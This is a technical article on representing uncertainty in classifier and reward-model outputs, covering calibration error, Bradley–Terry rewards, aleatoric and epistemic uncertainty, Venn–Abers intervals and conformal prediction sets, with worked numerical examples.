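# Representing uncertainty in classifier and reward model outputs beyond point probabilities

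## What a single probability leaves out

A classifier assigns an input one of several labels, such as "harmful" or "harmless" for a message, or "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan. Most classifiers also output a probability for each label. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use the score to train a language model or to pick the best of several responses.

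In both cases, a single number has to summarize everything the training data implied about the input. A probability of 0.5 may come from a thousand similar examples that split evenly, or from no similar examples at all, and the person who receives it cannot tell which. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have proposed several richer outputs to address this. These take more effort to compute and interpret, so this section explains what the single number leaves out and when the omission causes harm.

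### Where a classifier's probabilities come from

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one unbounded number per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It guarantees only that the results are positive and sum to one, which is true even for the logits of an untrained network. Whether 0.67 can be treated as a probability depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call a predictor perfectly calibrated if a fraction v of the inputs for which it outputs v turn out positive.

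Calibration is provably useful for making decisions. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9. Someone who knows the true probability of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 0.1. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can do no better, using the forecast alone, than to follow the same rule. This holds for every other decision and set of losses.

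The usual measure of departure from calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin m by its number of cases n_m:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

If half of the predictions have confidence 0.9 and are right 70% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.6 and are right 60% of the time, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

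Large networks often do badly on this measure. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) compared a 110-layer image classifier with a small older one and found the large network more accurate but far too confident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. The paper recommends temperature scaling, which takes little compute because it only divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data.

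The problem also affects classifiers built from language models. Guard models, which screen a chatbot's prompts and responses, typically compute their probabilities with a softmax over the logits of two words such as "safe" and "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine open guard models on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. On prompts written to evade safeguards, the model WildGuard reached an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. These figures show how poorly calibrated a good classifier can be, but they may not describe today's guard models, since the study tested 2024 models and left out commercial moderation services.

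ECE is sensitive to tiny changes in a model's outputs and to how it is estimated, so small differences in published values mean little. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common inputs, one always negative and one always positive. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for both has an ECE of 0. Changing the outputs to 0.499 for the negative input and 0.501 for the positive one is, if anything, an improvement, but it raises the ECE to 0.499. Binning hides this jump if the number of bins is odd and exposes it if the number is even. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) likewise describes binned estimates as biased and highly sensitive to such choices. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that the measured ECE of an unchanged model shrinks as the test set grows.

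Perfect calibration is a weak requirement. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. Two calibrated forecasters can give 60% and 30% for the same day without contradiction, because each number is an average over a different group of days. A medical classifier can be calibrated over all patients and still give inaccurate probabilities for a small group with an unusual history.

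Proper scoring rules catch the lazy forecaster. These are ways of scoring forecasts under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what they believe. Squared error is one. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is smallest at q = p. The logarithmic loss, minus the log of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual label, is another, and it is the loss on which developers train most classifiers. The first term of the formula belongs to the world, and no forecast can remove it. The second belongs to the forecaster. Data reveal only the sum, so a high score may mean that the outcomes are close to random or, as Gopalan and Hu point out, that they follow a pattern too complicated for the model.

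### Where a reward model's scores come from

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses, y and y', to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to turn pairwise comparisons into scores, links the choice to the rewards r:

p(y preferred to y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

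This is softmax with two labels. A reward difference of 1 gives a preference probability of 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts r to reduce the logarithmic loss on the annotators' choices.

The formula uses only differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the training loss, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Two reward models can differ by 10 on every response to a prompt and still agree on every comparison, so the gap between their rewards can be a misleading measure of uncertainty.

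Equal rewards are ambiguous in the same way as a probability of 0.5. Annotators may be split over the two responses, or the pair may be so unlike the training data that the scores are close to arbitrary.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The standard names for the two situations are aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even if the true probability is known, and epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the true probability. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer 50%, just as for the coin, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

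A Beta distribution can quantify the uncertainty about a probability. Beta(a, b) is a distribution over an unknown probability θ between 0 and 1, with mean a / (a + b). Each positive observation adds one to a, and each negative observation adds one to b. Under Beta(1, 1), every value of θ is equally plausible, while Beta(500, 500) puts about 95% of its weight between 0.47 and 0.53. Both have mean 0.5, so a classifier that outputs only the mean would output 0.5 in either case. After one positive observation, the mean of the first rises to 2/3, or about 0.667, while the mean of the second rises to 501/1001, or about 0.5005.

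If the distribution over the probability of a positive has mean m and variance V, observing one positive changes the probability that the next is positive from m to (V + m²)/m = m + V/m. Reporting only m omits V, so readers can't calculate how far the next piece of evidence should shift the estimate.

Researchers dispute whether the division into two kinds is sound. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves object that it depends on the setting. Two classes that overlap when a classifier has one feature may separate cleanly when it has two, in which case the apparent randomness was due to missing information. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about the coin, whose fall is predictable to anyone who knows its full physical state. In their lecture slides *Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, Chau, Hüllermeier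 and Sale (2026) give a sharper example. The sequence 116, 304, 194, 341 looks random until one learns that each number is the previous one times 237, modulo 971. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, cites recent doubts that the two kinds separate cleanly in large models at all.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and call the current usage incoherent. They mainly criticize a popular formula that treats the entropy of the averaged prediction as total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual candidate predictions as the aleatoric part, and the remainder as the epistemic part. For Beta(1,1) the total is 1 bit, of which the formula labels 0.72 aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. But the 0.72 is an estimate made with almost no information about θ, which could just as well be 0.01, in which case the irreducible part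 is only 0.08 bits. In simple models with exact inference, they found that the epistemic figure could be far from the reduction in uncertainty that unlimited data would bring. It still worked better than plain entropy for choosing which data to collect next, and they suggest that it tracks the gain from the next observation.

An alternative to the older division of uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts defines uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action in a given decision. This is the variance under squared error and the entropy under logarithmic loss. The reducible part is the amount by which further data is expected to lower that loss, so it depends on which data will be collected. This approach seems right, and it challenges how the older division calculates the two parts more than the idea behind it. It is still useful to ask whether more evidence would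 change a probability, provided one specifies which evidence.

### The case for the mean alone

A Bayesian has a strong reply to all of this. Suppose a person must choose an action a now, once, and wants the highest expected utility. Let u(a,1) and u(a,0) be the utilities if the label turns out positive or negative, and let Q be any distribution over θ, with mean m. Then

E_Q[θ · u(a,1) + (1 − θ) · u(a,0)] = m · u(a,1) + (1 − m) · u(a,0)

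The expression is linear in θ, so its average depends only on the mean, m. Beta(1,1) and Beta(500,500) both have mean 1/2, so they lead to the same action whatever the losses. The same argument holds for any number of labels.

Pearl (1987), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, describes a coin minted in a crooked gambler's basement. Someone forced to bet on the next toss, without knowing which way the coin might lean, must bet as though it were fair. Kyburg (1987), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, argues that probabilities of probabilities can always be replaced by an ordinary joint distribution over more variables.

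Pearl and Kyburg are both right, but neither shows that a bare 0.5 is a sufficient report. In Pearl's account of confidence, people are unsure of a probability when they can think of likely facts that would change it, and a model of how those facts bear on the outcome already contains this information. Kyburg's joint distribution contains it too, since two positives in a row have probability 0.333 under Beta(1,1) and 0.250 under Beta(500,500). Pearl and Kyburg reject a special notation for this information, but a user who receives only the final probability has neither the model nor the joint distribution.

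For reward models, the mean that suffices is the mean preference probability, which differs from the probability at the mean reward difference. If the reward difference is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the mean of σ(0) and σ(4) is 0.74, while the mean difference of 2 gives σ(2) = 0.88.

The proof assumes a single immediate choice, but many practical decisions don't fit that assumption. The first exception is when the decision maker can seek more information before choosing. Suppose a bet wins 1 if the next label is positive and loses 1 if it is negative, so at a mean of 0.5 its expected value is 0. Before deciding, the bettor may observe one other outcome governed by the same θ. Under Beta(1,1), a positive outcome raises the bet's value to 1/3, and the bettor declines the bet after a negative one. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the observation is worth half of 1/3, about 0.17. Under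 Beta(500,500) it is worth 0.0005. Pearl quotes a medical example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A new patient at a specialist clinic may have a 10% chance of gastric cancer simply because 10% of such patients do, and the doctor sensibly asks questions before doing anything invasive. The probability may still be 10% after the questions, but an endoscopy is now reasonable because further questions would hardly change it.

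The source of uncertainty also matters when a classifier can defer a case. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source may be irrelevant to an agent who is forced to decide, but they make an exception for one who can refuse or delay. Deferring to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer can get information that the classifier lacked.

Combining probabilities from different sources also requires knowing how much evidence is behind each one. Suppose one source outputs 0.8 based on 8 positives in 10 cases, and another outputs 0.2 based on 200 positives in 1,000. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.5, but pooling the cases gives 208 positives in 1,010, or about 0.21, assuming no case appears in both sources.

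A developer who generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest reward will tend to keep responses whose rewards are overestimated. This effect of optimising hard against a score is known as overoptimisation. In principle, a correct posterior mean would already allow for it, but a trained reward model outputs a fitted value that makes no such allowance.

### Four richer outputs

The alternatives to a point probability differ in how much information they give. The samples below all use the same message and three labels: threat, insult and harmless.

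| Output | What it states | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Probability interval | The probability of a label lies between a lower and an upper bound. | threat: 0.35 to 0.70 |
| Prediction set | The true label is among those listed, with a chosen long-run frequency. | {threat, insult}, at 90% |
| Credal set | Any distribution in this set over the labels is admissible, and none has more weight than another. | all mixtures of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.35, 0.45, 0.20) |
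| Second-order distribution | Some values of the label probabilities are more plausible than others, by stated amounts. | Dirichlet(5, 3, 2), the Beta distribution's extension to several labels, with mean (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |

A second-order distribution still has a mean, so the one-line proof applies to it. A credal set has no single mean until someone assigns weights to the distributions in it, and acting on it requires a further rule, such as choosing the action whose worst case over the set is least bad. Chau and colleagues note that one can always reduce a credal set to a single distribution, but doing so discards some of the uncertainty the set represented.

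These outputs also differ greatly in how well data can test them. A prediction set either contains the observed label or doesn't, so anyone with labelled cases can count how often the sets are right. An interval of 0.35 to 0.70 for the probability that a message is a threat is harder to check, because nobody observes the true probability. Learning that the message is a threat neither confirms nor refutes the interval. A Dirichlet distribution is harder still to check. Chau and colleagues name this missing ground truth as the main difficulty in evaluating such outputs. Researchers often test them indirectly instead, by measuring whether the extra information improves a later task, such as deciding which cases a classifier should decline to answer.

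## Two probabilities per input: the Venn–Abers predictor

The Venn–Abers predictor produces probability intervals. Such intervals are hard to check because true probabilities are not observed, but the predictor partly avoids this problem. It converts a classifier's score into two probabilities, p0 and p1, and a theorem guarantees that one of them is calibrated, whatever the classifier. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) introduced the method for problems with two labels, 0 (negative) and 1 (positive).

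### Fitting the calibration data twice

The method uses isotonic regression, which turns scores into probabilities by assuming only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The algorithm takes calibration cases, which are labelled cases kept out of the classifier's training, and sorts them by score. Each case's label is its initial fitted value. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the algorithm merges the two into a block and replaces both with the block's average. It repeats this until the values never decrease. Each fitted value is then the share of positives in its block.

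The version of Venn–Abers in common use comes from Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*. For each test case, it works as follows:

1. Add the test case to the calibration cases with label 0, fit isotonic regression, and read off the fitted value at the test case. This is p0.
2. Change the test case's label to 1, fit again, and read off p1.

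Suppose the calibration scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with labels 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the test case has a score of 0.6.

| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 (test) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, trying 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted values | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Labels, trying 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted values | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

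In both fits, the positive at 0.5 comes before a negative at 0.7, so the algorithm merges all examples scored from 0.5 to 0.7 into one block. One of the block's three examples is positive when the test label is 0, so p0 = 1/3, and two are positive when it is 1, so p1 = 2/3. The same procedure works for a reward model if the score is the reward difference between two responses and the label records which one the annotator preferred.

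Many applications need a single probability p. Vovk and Petej choose the one with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the extra loss from reporting p instead of the value for the true label. Under logarithmic loss, the regret is ln((1 − p0)/(1 − p)) if the label is 0 and ln(p1/p) if it is 1. Setting the two equal gives

p = p1 / (1 − p0 + p1)

which is (2/3)/(4/3) = 0.5 in the example. Plain isotonic regression on the five calibration cases also gives 0.5 here, but the methods differ at the extremes. For a test score of 0.05, isotonic regression outputs 0, and the logarithmic loss is infinite if the case turns out positive. Venn–Abers outputs 0 and 1/3, which merge to 0.25.

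The original 2012 method also retrains the classifier with each trial label, so it needs two training runs per test case. Vovk and Petej tried training once and reusing the training data for calibration, but they showed that this can lose the guarantee. A classifier that memorizes its training data may score every new input higher than any input it has seen, which makes both probabilities too high. Keeping the calibration cases separate from the training data avoids this.

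### What the theorem guarantees

Let Y be the true label of the test case, and let P_Y be p0 if Y is 0 and p1 if Y is 1. If the calibration cases and the test case are independent draws from the same distribution, then

E(Y | P_Y) = P_Y

Among cases where P_Y is 2/3, for instance, two thirds are positive.

The example shows why. Suppose the test case is positive, so the last row of the table is the fit to the true labels. Someone who sees the six cases without knowing which is the test case should consider each equally likely to be it. If they learn that its fitted value is 2/3, it must be one of the three cases in the middle block, two of which are positive. This argument only needs the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (van der Laan and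 Alaa, 2025) proves the result under that weaker assumption.

Picking out P_Y requires the label that the classifier is trying to predict, so the theorem doesn't cover p0 alone, p1 alone or the merged value. Some limitation of this kind is unavoidable, because it is generally impossible to guarantee exact calibration of a single prediction from a finite sample (Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel, 2026, *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*). Predicting the overall share of positives for every case would be calibrated, but even that share is unknown.

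The true probability can lie outside the interval from p0 to p1, although *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) states that the interval is guaranteed to contain it. Venn–Abers is one of the Venn predictors, which group the cases by any rule that ignores their order and output the share of positives in the test case's group under each trial label. The theorem behind the Venn–Abers guarantee holds for all Venn predictors, including one that puts every case in a single group. With 499 positives among 999 calibration cases, that predictor outputs 0.499 and 0.500 for every input. If half of the inputs are certain to be positive and the other half certain to be negative, every true probability is 0 or 1 and lies outside the interval.

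At the opposite extreme, a predictor that puts each case in its own group always outputs p0 = 0 and p1 = 1. P_Y is then the label itself, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. So the theorem is useful in practice only if p0 and p1 are close together, as Vovk and Petej acknowledge, and the grouping separates likely positives from unlikely ones.

The expected values of p0 and p1 must therefore lie on either side of the overall share of positives, which is easy to check with labelled data. Suppose that p0 averages 0.20 and p1 averages 0.24 over a large test set, but 35% of the cases are positive. If the calibration set was also large, the test cases probably come from a different distribution than the calibration cases.

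### What the width measures

If both fits put the test case in the same block, the width p1 − p0 is one divided by the number of cases in that block, including the test case. The block of three in the example gives a width of 1/3, and a block of 1,000 would give 0.001. This formula doesn't hold when the blocks differ, but the width is still how much the fit at that score changes when the test case's label changes from 0 to 1.

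A wide interval therefore indicates a shortage of calibration data near the score. It doesn't measure ignorance about the particular input, because the method uses only the input's score. Every message with a score of 0.6 gets the same interval. Even a message in a language absent from the classifier's training data gets a narrow interval if its score falls where calibration cases are plentiful.

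The slower 2012 method captures somewhat more uncertainty, because retraining shows how much the classifier depends on one example. Vovk and Petej point out that a very flexible classifier can produce a wide gap between the two probabilities even with a very large data set. The faster version holds the classifier fixed, so it misses this source of uncertainty.

Applied work often reads more into the interval's width. *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (2026), which concerns two-stage clinical decisions such as whether and how to change a patient's medication, uses p1 − p0 as its measure of epistemic uncertainty. It interprets a wide interval as high ambiguity about whether the patient needs the change. But suppose a block contains 999 calibration patients, of whom 500 needed a change. The interval for a new patient in that block is 0.500 to 0.501, only 0.001 wide, even though the patient is about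 as likely to need a change as not.

*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), a study of predicting when drivers will change lanes, keeps the interval but acknowledges that the guarantee does not strictly apply to its setting. This is defensible if the interval is used only to measure sensitivity to one label. Without the guarantee, however, both ends may be miscalibrated.

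### How well the merged probability performs

The main benchmarks evaluate the merged probability, so they test how well Venn–Abers calibrates a classifier, but not whether the interval is useful. Vovk and Petej used nine small data sets and six kinds of classifier. When each method was paired with its best classifier, either Venn–Abers or its shortcut had the lowest logarithmic loss on eight of the nine data sets. Isotonic regression applied directly had infinite loss in every experiment. Vovk and colleagues compared the newer version with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. With 1,000 calibration cases, a naive Bayes classifier had a loss of 0.484 with Venn–Abers and 0.553 with Platt scaling.

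Manokhin and Grønhaug ran a much larger comparison, with 21 classifiers and five calibration methods on real tabular data. Venn–Abers reduced logarithmic loss by 14.2% on average, the most of any method, and improved it in 63.2% of instances. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, was close behind at 13.7% and helped slightly more often. The strongest classifiers seldom benefited, and some got worse, perhaps partly because holding out calibration cases left less data for training. Venn–Abers also more than doubled the average processing time for predictions. These results make Venn–Abers a sensible default for a poorly calibrated classifier, but it may not help a strong one.

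Vovk and Petej merged p0 and p1 into a single value only to compare their method with others, not to replace the pair. They believe that the gap between p0 and p1 carries valuable information about uncertainty, but none of these benchmarks tests this.

### Venn calibration for other outcomes

Van der Laan and Alaa extend the method from two labels to numerical outcomes and other loss functions. Their procedure tries every possible outcome for the test case, recalibrates the model each time, and collects the resulting predictions into a set. Under squared error, this set contains a calibrated prediction, meaning that the average outcome among cases with prediction v is v. Trying every number is impossible, but trying only the smallest and largest possible outcomes is often enough to find the ends of the set.

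This calibration holds on average over the calibration sets one might have drawn, so some error remains with any one fixed set of n cases. For the isotonic version, van der Laan and Alaa prove that, under some technical conditions, the mean squared calibration error of each prediction in the Venn–Abers set shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/3). At that rate, eight times as much data cuts the error to a quarter.

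Later methods do not require a smallest and largest possible outcome. *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) handles unbounded outcomes by adding an element of conformal prediction, a method for building sets with guaranteed coverage. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel also use prediction sets for the outcome to obtain intervals that contain a calibrated prediction with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

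Van der Laan and Alaa also address models that are calibrated overall but wrong for a subgroup. Their Venn multicalibration produces a set containing a prediction whose average error is zero in every group on a list chosen in advance. Longer lists require more data. Their experiments rescaled outcomes to lie between 0 and 1 and imposed conditions on every feature. The sets had an average width of 0.009 on a data set with 4,354 cases and 18 features, and 0.665 on one with 797 cases and 101 features.

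The wide sets were a useful warning on the data set with 101 features, where ordinary recalibration to a single value raised the calibration error from 0.010 to 0.021. The prediction computed with the true outcome had an error of only 0.006, but identifying that prediction requires already knowing the outcome.

### Ranking and scoring intervals

A common measure of how well a classifier ranks cases is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Li and Engelhard (2026), in *Interval-Based AUC(iAUC)*, extend it to intervals from any method. If the positive's interval lies entirely above the negative's, the ranking is correct. If it lies entirely below, the ranking is wrong, and if the two overlap, the pair is unranked. Writing L1 and U1 for the ends of the positive's interval and L0 and U0 for those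 of the negative's, they define

AUC_L = P(L1 > U0)

AUC_U = 1 − P(U1 < L0)

AUC_L counts unranked pairs as failures, and AUC_U counts them as successes. A third measure, uAUC, is the share of correct rankings among the ranked pairs. All three can be estimated from ordinary labels, without knowing any true probability.

Li and Engelhard tested these measures on the medical records of 768 women, predicting who would develop diabetes within five years. They trained 300 logistic regressions on random resamples of the training data and used the middle 90% of each patient's predictions as her interval. The intervals ranked 60.7% of pairs correctly and 5.6% wrongly, and left 33.7% unranked. The uAUC was therefore 0.916, compared with an ordinary AUC of 0.831 for the average prediction.

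That improvement is weak evidence that the intervals add information beyond the scores, because pairs with similar scores are the hardest to rank and leaving them out should raise accuracy anyway. A fairer baseline would drop the same number of pairs, choosing those with the smallest score differences, but Li and Engelhard compare only with the AUC over all pairs. Venn–Abers intervals can leave a pair unranked but can never reverse the order given by the scores, because p0 and p1 both rise or stay level as the score rises.

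Li and Engelhard also prove bounds on AUC*, the best AUC that any classifier could achieve on the same data:

AUC_L − p_pair ≤ AUC* ≤ AUC_U + p_pair

Here p_pair is the probability that at least one of the two intervals misses the true probability of its case. If the miss rates are α1 for positives and α0 for negatives, then p_pair = α1 + α0 − α1α0. These rates can't be determined from labels, so the bounds depend on an assumption that users usually can't check. The Venn–Abers theorem doesn't justify this assumption because it doesn't guarantee that the interval contains the true probability.

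The bounds are also loose. In a simulation where AUC* was known to be 0.764, the bounds were 0.574 and 0.903 with miss rates of 1%, and 0.459 and 0.992 with 5%. If the 90% intervals in the diabetes study missed exactly 10% of the true probabilities in each class, p_pair would be 0.19. The lower bound would be about 0.42, which is worse than random ranking, and the upper bound would exceed 1.

A more direct test is whether intervals improve a system's performance on its task. Tong and Appelbaum (1986), in *Experiments with Interval-Valued Uncertainty*, tried this with a rule-based system for full-text document search. They tested one interval model based on probability and another based on many-valued logic, and concluded that intervals added little to the system's ability to capture the uncertainty in its reasoning. They conjectured that representing the meaning of the problem well matters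 more than which formal model of uncertainty is used. Their system reasoned from rules, so the result is only weak evidence about trained classifiers.

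## A set of labels with a coverage guarantee: conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the label itself, rather than about probabilities as Venn–Abers does. It turns a classifier's output into a prediction set that contains the true label with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this coverage holds for any classifier and any number of calibration cases. A poor classifier needs larger sets to reach the same coverage.

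### The split conformal algorithm

The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses n labelled calibration cases that played no part in training the classifier. The user chooses an error rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Score each calibration case by 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to its true label.
2. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
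3. For a new input, keep every label for which 1 minus its probability is at most the threshold.

With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, since 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.72, a label is in the set when its probability is at least 0.28. A classifier output of (0.45, 0.33, 0.15, 0.07) over four labels then gives a set of the first two labels. An output of (0.27, 0.26, 0.25, 0.22) gives an empty set.

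If the calibration set is very small, the coverage guarantee still holds, but the prediction sets are useless. With 8 cases and α = 0.1, step 2 requires the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains every label. A finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration cases for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage.

The same steps work for a reward model if the label records which of two responses an annotator preferred. If the set contains both labels, the model cannot separate the responses at the chosen error rate. For numerical outcomes, such as human ratings, the usual score is the absolute difference between the rating and the prediction. If the threshold is 1.5, a prediction of 7 becomes the interval from 5.5 to 8.5. Every interval has the same width unless the score divides the error by an estimate of how large errors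 usually are for similar inputs. Researchers have applied such intervals to the scores that language models give when acting as judges.

### Why the sets reach their coverage

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that all their orderings are equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution and draws without replacement from a fixed pool both meet this condition. The classifier was trained on other data, so it treats all 20 cases in the example alike, and their scores are exchangeable too.

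The score of the new case, computed with its true label, is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, assuming no ties. If its rank is 18 or lower, at most 17 calibration scores are below it, so it does not exceed the 18th smallest of them. If its rank is 19 or 20, at least 18 calibration scores are below it, and it exceeds the threshold. The true label is in the set exactly when its score is at most the threshold, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. In general,

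P(true label in set) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1)

whenever the threshold is finite. This is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage.

As with Venn–Abers, reusing the training cases for calibration would invalidate the argument, in this case by making the threshold too low. Full conformal prediction doesn't need held-out data. Much like the original Venn–Abers method, it retrains the classifier with each possible label for the new case. This uses the data more efficiently but requires one training run per label for every new input.

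The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so the coverage from any one calibration set can be higher or lower. For independent cases without ties, coverage with the example's 19 calibration cases follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which means there is about an 8% chance that long-run coverage is below 80%. The theorem holds with 19 cases, but that is too few for most practical purposes. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%.

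### Empty sets and adaptive scores

An empty set never contains the true label. The guarantee permits this, since it allows 10% of sets to miss, but it is awkward for users. The output (0.27, 0.26, 0.25, 0.22) is almost as uncertain as a four-label classifier's output can be, and the user gets no label. Adding the most probable label to every empty set would preserve coverage, since a larger set can only cover more, but the resulting one-label set would look like the output for an easy case.

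The cause is the score, which considers each label's probability by itself. The proof only uses ranks, so developers are free to choose another score. Romano, Sesia and Candès proposed adaptive prediction sets, or APS, in 2020. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, test a simple version in which a label's score is the total probability of all labels more probable than it. The new scores need their own threshold, which is 0.60 in this illustration:

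| Classifier output | Labels kept by the original score | APS scores | Labels kept by APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 1 | 0, 0.90, 0.96, 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.45, 0.33, 0.15, 0.07 | 2 | 0, 0.45, 0.78, 0.93 | 2 |
| 0.27, 0.26, 0.25, 0.22 | 0 | 0, 0.27, 0.53, 0.78 | 3 |

The sets now grow as the output becomes less certain. The most probable label always scores 0, so no set is empty. The original APS adds a random fraction of the label's own probability to the score. This breaks the many ties at 0 and brings coverage closer to the target, but it can produce empty sets again.

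When there are hundreds of labels, APS can fill a set with unlikely ones, because their small probabilities add up slowly to the threshold. Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a fixed penalty to a label's score for each place it falls below a chosen rank. With a penalty of 0.1 for each place after the second, the last two scores in the bottom row rise from 0.53 and 0.78 to 0.63 and 0.98. Calibration applies the same penalties, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

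Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* that adaptive sets are usually larger. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, keeping all labels above a fixed probability gives the smallest average set for a given coverage. The original score is therefore better for short lists, while an adaptive score is better if users will read set size as a sign of difficulty.

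### Individuals, groups and rare classes

The 90% guarantee applies only to the average over cases, which is known as marginal coverage. It does not mean that a particular set has a 90% chance of containing the true label. An empty set, for example, has no chance of containing it, and a set of all labels is certain to. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that applied papers nevertheless sometimes describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty.

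No method can guarantee useful 90% coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data. If inputs vary continuously, a finite sample almost never contains the same input twice, so it can't rule out a tiny region around the new input where a different label is always correct. That label could be any of them, so a method that works for every distribution has to include each label at least 90% of the time, however implausible it looks. The problem disappears if there are only a few distinct inputs and enough calibration cases for each.

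Marginal coverage can also hide large differences between groups. If 80% of patients belong to a group with 95% coverage and the rest to a group with 70%, overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. The simplest fix is to compute a separate threshold for each group from its own calibration cases. This requires more data and only protects groups specified in advance.

Rare classes are a harder version of this problem because the group depends on the unknown true label. Ding and colleagues studied it with Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs with thousands of images of some species and only a few of others. Standard conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target gave sets averaging 1.57 labels. However, 421 of the 1,081 species had coverage below 50%, so most sets for photographs of those species omitted the correct label. Common species dominate the average coverage because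 they have most of the photographs.

Classwise conformal prediction computes one threshold per label, using only the calibration cases with that label. This guarantees 90% coverage for every species, and no species fell below 50%, but the average set grew to 780 labels. The sets are this large because a species with fewer than 9 calibration cases has an infinite threshold, so every set includes it.

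Ding and colleagues propose two compromises. One, prevalence-adjusted softmax, divides each label's probability by how common the label is in the training data. A species with probability 0.50 that makes up 5% of the photographs gets a ratio of 10, while a species with probability 0.01 that makes up 0.01% gets a ratio of 100 and enters the set sooner. The method raised the average set size to 2.57 and cut the number of species with coverage below 50% to 180. If the probabilities were correct, it would achieve the highest possible average of the species' coverage rates for its set size. It can also give extra weight to chosen labels. Doing so for 33 at-risk species improved their coverage and made the sets only slightly larger.

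The other compromise averages the standard and classwise thresholds. Putting 99% of the weight on the classwise threshold reduced the average set size from 780 labels to 7.6. The guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 80%, but the measured coverage stayed close to 90%.

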